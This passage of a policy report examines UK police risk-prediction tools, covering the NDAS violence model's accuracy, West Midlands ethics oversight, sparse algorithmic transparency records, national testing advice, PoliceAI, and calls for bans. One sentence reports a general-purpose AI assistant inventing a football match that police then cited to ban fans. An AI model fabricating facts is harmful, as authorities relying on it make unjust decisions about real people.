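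About 7,600 of the 400,000 people in the data (1.9%) would commit serious violence. NDAS suggested that the model might identify 2,000 people at "elevated risk", at least 600 of whom would commit serious violence. If the number were close to 600, the model's precision would be about 30%, roughly 16 times the base rate, but it would miss about 92% of the people who went on to commit serious violence.

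NDAS therefore proposed combining the model with lists that police already made. It reconstructed how Project Guardian, a West Midlands operation against knife crime, would have selected people from past data, and checked which of them the model also flagged. The last row of this table follows from the other two:

| | People | Later serious violence | Serious violence with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
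| Selected by Project Guardian | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |
| Also flagged by the model | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Not flagged by the model | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 (6%) |

This was the right kind of comparison, because it tested whether the model added anything to what police already did. The result was weak, because a gap between 45% and 31% could easily arise by chance in groups this small and the figures came from a single snapshot of old data. If police had concentrated on the 29 people both methods selected, they would also have missed 11 of the 24 who went on to commit serious violence. NDAS called the results preliminary and said the model was not ready for use.

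The committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. Members said the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) had not explained how the model would improve existing decisions, why its accuracy was sufficient, or how police would avoid treating young people unjustly. They had raised these concerns more than once. In November 2021 NDAS described the model as paused because it used predictive analytics (NDAS, 2021). NDAS closed in 2022.

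### Did the committee's advice make a difference?

Oswald and colleagues' 2024 study is the main evaluation of the committee. They interviewed ten committee members, six people from the lab and the police, and ten community representatives. They also read the minutes and looked at two of the lab's tools in operation, the offender management tool and a planner for seasonal changes in crime. Oswald led the study while chairing the committee, and the minutes list another author, Claire Paterson-Young, as a member. In *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022), Oswald had already drawn lessons for other forces from the committee's work. Favourable findings from people so closely involved need outside confirmation, though their involvement also makes their criticisms of the committee more persuasive.

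The study found that the committee's advice had changed some projects and helped stop others. The removal of fruitless searches is the clearest example, because the minutes record the objection and later papers confirm the change. A police representative could not recall ignoring any recommendation.

The committee's part in stopping the Most Serious Violence model is less clear. Oswald and colleagues write that the project did not proceed partly because of the committee's concerns about accuracy, and that the coding error came to light later. Members may well have objected to the 54% figure before anyone knew it was wrong, as one interviewee recalled. But NDAS reported the error in March 2020, and the committee did not advise rejection until July, so by then the developers had given up on the original model and the committee was advising against its replacement.

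No public document systematically records whether the force followed the committee's advice. The committee tracks its questions and recommendations, but some members considered the tracker inadequate, and one member could not tell whether the process made a real difference or was "tick-box compliance". The terms of reference allow members to examine the results of projects in use, but in practice nothing requires a project to return to the committee after a set time, and interviewees said that updates were irregular.

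The offender management model returned to the committee in November 2022, with the evaluation that reported its fall in precision. The minutes of that meeting and later ones record no comment on the fall, although the committee had insisted on validation in 2019. Members may have discussed the fall, since minutes are not a full transcript.

Part of the difficulty is technical. For example, an early version of the model used software to sort the text of police logs into topics, then used the topics as inputs to its forecasts. The briefing papers named the sorting method but did not explain that the model used its results. Generalist members relied on a few specialists to notice such details.

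Some police thought the committee had too much influence. One representative complained that finished tools were not in use because staff were waiting for permission, although the chief constable was free to go ahead. The terms of reference do give the chief constable that freedom, and a force that treats advice as a veto makes it unclear who is responsible for the decision. A force might also treat approval as proof that a tool works. The committee does not run its own tests, so its advice can only be as good as the evidence the lab provides.

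Police and committee members also disagreed about whether the committee should question what officers do with a forecast. Several police representatives regarded this as an operational matter for the chief constable. Members replied that they could not judge a tool without knowing how it would be used. The members have the better argument on risk tools, because the harm from a false positive depends on what officers do next.

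The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. Despite the broader name, Police Professional's *Who governs the algorithm?* still describes its job as advising on projects proposed by the lab. That remit would not have covered the general-purpose AI assistant that generated a reference to a football match that never took place. The force cited that match in its case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a game in Birmingham in November 2025.

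## Public records, national science advice and independent testing

The West Midlands committee mainly reviews one force's tools. Elsewhere in England and Wales, the public may not know that a risk tool exists. In 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee found that police forces had no systematic obligation to disclose their use of advanced technology (quoted in Zilka and colleagues, 2023). Forces still have no such obligation, although they now receive plenty of advice on what to publish and test.

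### What the law requires

The clearest legal minimum comes from the 2020 *Bridges* judgment on facial recognition. The Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken the public sector equality duty, the part of the Equality Act 2010 that makes public bodies consider how their decisions affect different groups. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The court reached this ruling without finding that the software was biased. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force.

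The same duty applies to risk tools. Leaving ethnicity out of the inputs, as Durham and the West Midlands did, is unlikely to be enough, because a tool can still make more errors for one group than for another. But the judgment does not specify how large a difference is acceptable or how many cases a force must test.

Data protection law adds some duties. When police use personal data to fight crime, they mostly come under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, according to *Crime and Policing Bill* (Katz, 2026), a letter from a government whip to another peer. Forces must employ a data protection officer and assess any use of data that poses a high risk to people's rights. The law's extra safeguards for automated decisions cover only those made without meaningful human involvement, so they will usually not apply when a custody sergeant sees a risk rating and then makes the decision.

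### What a transparency record contains

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is the UK government's template for public bodies to publish how they use algorithmic tools. Completed records appear on GOV.UK. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), estimates that a team that already has the information needs three to five hours to fill in the template.

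| Part of the template | What the public body describes |
|---|---|
| Overview | What the tool does and why, in a few sentences for the general public |
| Owner and responsibility | The team, the senior person accountable and any outside supplier |
| Description and rationale | The tool's purpose and benefits, the previous process and the alternatives |
| Decision-making process | What staff see, how they review it, their training and how people can appeal |
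| Technical specification and data | The type of model, its performance, the data behind it and any sensitive attributes |
| Risks and impact assessments | What could go wrong, what the body has done about it and which assessments it has completed |

Public bodies can complete the performance field without a validation study. They choose their own metrics, although the guidance suggests precision and recall (sensitivity) among others. They should also describe any bias tests they have done. A force could fill in this field with only a flattering figure for overall accuracy.

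Government departments have had to publish records of some algorithmic tools since February 2024. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also applies this requirement to arm's-length bodies that serve the public, such as the prison and probation service. The requirement covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. One of the policy's examples is a tool that scores the risk of harm associated with a detainee. A tool like HART would therefore need a public record if the prison service used it, but not if a police force did.

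Departments may leave out anything they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, such as details that would threaten national security or help people cheat the tool. They should normally still publish a less detailed record, except in the rare case where they could not confirm that the tool exists.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is only a recommendation for the police. In January 2026 Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a law that would require forces to publish records for tools affecting people's rights. She cited the Metropolitan Police's gangs matrix, an unlawful system that scored individuals for risk. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) gives the government's reasons for refusing. Lord Katz said the ATRS was meant for departments and arm's-length bodies, not for operationally independent police forces. He also argued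 that its technical detail would bury key information in jargon, and that disclosing every tool without the usual exemptions could reveal police tactics.

These are weak reasons for having no duty to publish. The template already begins with a short description for general readers, and Parliament could give police the same exemptions as departments. Chief constables must already follow equality and data protection law despite their operational independence, and they would still decide which tools to use if they had a duty to publish.

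### The two police records

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had received two algorithmic transparency records from police by September 2024 and published both, according to its *Response* to a freedom of information request. In June 2026, the list of organisations on GOV.UK's *Algorithmic transparency records* page still had only two police entries, one for West Midlands Police and one shared by Hampshire and Thames Valley. These entries cover three of the 43 forces in England and Wales, and neither record describes a risk tool that officers were using.

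In October 2022, West Midlands Police (2022) published its record of a one-off analysis of investigations into rape and other serious sexual offences. The force's Data Analytics Lab wanted to know which factors, such as the number of officers on a case, made a charge more likely. The lab had given its findings to the investigating department in February 2020, more than two and a half years before the record was published.

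The record lists four statistical methods and 24 variables, but no measure of how well the models fitted the data. It gives a potential improvement of about 30% in successful outcomes without extra officers, but readers have to look for the reasoning in committee papers from January 2020. The force wrote "N/A" in the field for the senior person responsible.

The force also described bias as "not applicable" because the analysis explained past results and did not predict new ones. That does not rule out bias, because the analysis included the apparent ethnicity of victims and suspects and informed decisions about how to allocate cases. If officers had investigated some groups' cases less thoroughly, the findings could have reflected that.

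Some of the gaps exist because the force's version of the template had no field for accuracy. In the same month, October 2022, the lab evaluated its trial of the offender management model, which forecast what individual offenders would do. Two years later the force still had not published an ATRS record for that model, which is a more serious problem than the gaps in the template.

Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a more informative record while their tool was still in development. The Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT) is a random forest that forecasts whether more domestic offending will follow within a year and how serious it will be. DASH had graded 46.83% of cases correctly by DARAT's definitions of risk. An early version of DARAT was right in about 67% of cases, 20 percentage points more than DASH, and was nearly three times as sensitive to high-harm outcomes.

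The forces did not give the sensitivity itself, the precision or the base rate, so readers cannot work out how many victims DARAT would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. Even a tool three times as sensitive as the officers' DASH grades in Turner and colleagues' study would miss five in six of the victims who later suffered serious harm.

The two forces still had more bias checks to do before any trial. They also expected to require stronger evidence from officers to lower DARAT's rating than to raise it. That is sensible if the aim is to protect victims, but it gives the tool more influence than "advisory" suggests.

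Other forces use risk tools without publishing a record. Statewatch's *England and Wales* reported in August 2026 that West Yorkshire Police used Corvus IOM Case, which scores how likely a person is to reoffend. West Yorkshire was not on the GOV.UK list in June.

Police do not seem to oppose the standard in principle. *The UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, by Oswald, Chambers and colleagues, draws on interviews with people from police forces and their suppliers, held while the government was piloting the standard. It concludes that transparency is achievable for policing, and that publishing records could help forces earn trust and learn from each other. Participants worried that the public would misjudge a tool's dangers if nobody compared it with existing methods. This is a good reason to publish such comparisons, as Hampshire and Thames Valley did.

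Voluntary publication has produced few records, however. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) described the ATRS team's plans to extend the standard to more of the public sector and to assess whether existing records were achieving their purpose. The example it gave for the extension was the remaining arm's-length bodies, not the police.

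### National advice on testing

The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, a post at the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), has advised UK policing on science and technology since 2021. The adviser's fund for trials has paid for tests of AI that summarises case files, according to the government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). But each force's chief officer decides whether to use a tool, and does not need the adviser's approval.

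The NPCC's science and technology strategy sets out how police should understand, commission and use science. The College of Policing (2025), the professional body for police in England and Wales, followed the strategy's structure in its guidance on data-driven technologies, which contains the most demanding national advice on evidence. In *Embed*, the part on testing, the College says a force should first try a tool in a controlled environment. The results should show that the tool is accurate and effective for its purpose, and that it "works better than existing approaches and/or delivers a new policing capability". If they do not, the project's leaders should consider redesigning or abandoning it.

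The College of Policing wants forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much others have tested it. Its *Evolve* adds that forces should write down their criteria for success in a design report and evaluate the tool as part of formal validation.

Durham would have met some of this advice with HART, but not the advice to finish the comparison before using the tool. The advice also has two loopholes. First, a tool that delivers a "new capability" does not have to work better than existing approaches, and a developer could describe almost any forecast as new. Second, the College of Policing explains that forces may follow the guidance more or less closely depending on a technology's likely impact and risk. A force that is unsure can ask the Chief Scientific Adviser's office, but it makes the first judgement itself.

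All chief constables in England and Wales have also signed the NPCC's covenant on AI, a set of principles for transparent, responsible and accountable use. Katz writes that under the covenant, officers must not accept AI outputs uncritically and forces must have processes to ensure that officers use their own judgement. The NPCC has since added an AI strategy and an adoption playbook with more detailed guidance. Officers may not make better decisions by using their own judgement, since a Durham officer who overruled HART might have been introducing an error rather than correcting one.

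The College says it does not set performance metrics for each type of technology. Equality law, data protection law, the ATRS and the covenant do not set a minimum precision or sensitivity for risk tools either, or require a particular kind of study, such as a two-year follow-up or a randomised trial. Only equality law and data protection law are binding. As Doocey pointed out, a force that ignores the advice to publish an ATRS record breaks no law.

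### PoliceAI's tests and register

In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing, with £75 million over three years. The College of Policing hosts it. The centre's AI Lab will develop, adjust and test tools, including commercial products, and give chief officers the test results before they buy or use a tool. The government promised independent tests of AI models for accuracy and bias in the launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, building on its tests of live facial recognition.

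A national centre could test risk tools for the many forces that lack the staff to do it themselves. But risk tools are harder to test than facial recognition. A laboratory can run facial recognition software on photographs of people whose identities are known and check the results immediately. To test a two-year forecast, it must either wait two years or use old police records. It would also need records from each force that plans to use the tool, and the test could not detect bias in those records.

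The government has not explained who will carry out the independent tests. If the AI Lab does, it will be independent of the force and the supplier, but it will belong to an organisation whose job is to help police adopt AI quickly, and it may have adjusted the tool it is testing. PoliceAI would do better to have outside researchers test anything it has worked on.

PoliceAI's priorities for its first year include case files, the disclosure of evidence and the analysis of CCTV, but not risk tools. According to the factsheet, PoliceAI will not make ethical judgements about whether police should use a tool. Chief officers remain responsible for those judgements.

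PoliceAI also plans a public register of the AI tools that forces use. Each entry will cover a tool's purpose, its risks and how the force has reduced them, the officer accountable for it, and the steps taken to ensure it is reliable. The government expects every chief constable to contribute and says it "will act" if they do not, but it has not said how. The exemptions will probably match those in freedom of information law.

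The government promised a first version of the register by the autumn, and the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* gave the same date. As of 6 December 2026, PoliceAI did not appear to have published it, so it was unclear whether the register would include risk tools.

Some risk tools could fall outside the register, depending on how PoliceAI defines AI. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser's definition requires a machine that learns, generalises or infers meaning, "thereby reproducing or surpassing human intelligence". A harm score that adds up weighted offences, like the one on the dashboard West Midlands Police proposed in 2024, might not meet this definition, even though officers could use it to decide whom to watch.

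The government has not promised that entries will include validation results. A force could therefore report that it had tested a tool without revealing that two in three of its high-risk forecasts were wrong, as HART's were in 2013.

### Prohibition or binding rules

Some campaigners believe that no amount of testing would make these tools acceptable. Amnesty International UK called for a ban on predictive policing in its 2025 report *Automated Racism*, and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group also wants one. Amnesty argues that police records reflect discriminatory practices, such as the disproportionate use of stop and search on Black people, so forecasts based on those records send police back to the same communities. StopWatch, which campaigns on stop and search, made a similar objection to the College's guidance, saying that neither a transparency report nor an evaluation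 would adequately remedy unrepresentative data.

The campaigners are right that evaluation cannot fully answer this objection. The objection matters most when a forecast leads police to watch or stop someone. The case for a ban is weaker for a tool like DARAT, which would help police decide which victims get protection. Without it, officers would keep using DASH or their own judgement, both of which have biases.

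Other critics would allow the tools under binding rules. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the human rights group Liberty, calls for mandatory independent testing before use, continuous monitoring, and a ban on any system found to be unsafe or discriminatory. Liberty also wants a regulator to enforce these rules, and a right for people to know about and challenge decisions made with AI. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also backed binding rules in September 2026. Researchers at Northumbria University who mapped the use of AI in criminal justice recommend mandatory transparency and independent national evaluation of tools other than facial recognition.

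The government says existing law and guidance already demand a great deal. Katz told the Lords that forces should be able to show that their tools are necessary, proportionate and fair, and should monitor how the tools perform for different groups. He said police should not use a tool that fails these standards, and that they need rigorous testing and strong human review if they cannot see how a system works. Alex Murray, PoliceAI's interim director, has promised to explain how its chosen tools work and how it evaluates them.

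These standards are close to what Liberty wants, but no regulator has to check that a risk tool meets them before a force uses it. The courts can intervene afterwards, as they did in *Bridges*, but only if somebody knows about the tool and can bring a case. A duty to disclose would therefore make the existing law easier to enforce, even if Parliament added no new standards.

Ministers also cite public support. Katz referred to government research that found strong support for police use of AI. However, Enfield Dispatch's *Transparency 'really important' as Met Police expands use of AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Londoners in a Police Foundation survey that year opposed the police using AI "generally", while 33% supported it. About eight in ten of the Londoners surveyed supported new technology in police work. These questions are too broad to show much about what people think of forecasts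 about individuals.

The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into technology in policing on 25 November 2026. The committee is asking how well forces use technology, including AI, whether the government's plans for national procurement will help, and what governance would keep its use proportionate and maintain public confidence (*New inquiry*, 2026). No question deals specifically with the accuracy of risk tools, although witnesses could raise it under governance. Written evidence is due by 3 February 2027.
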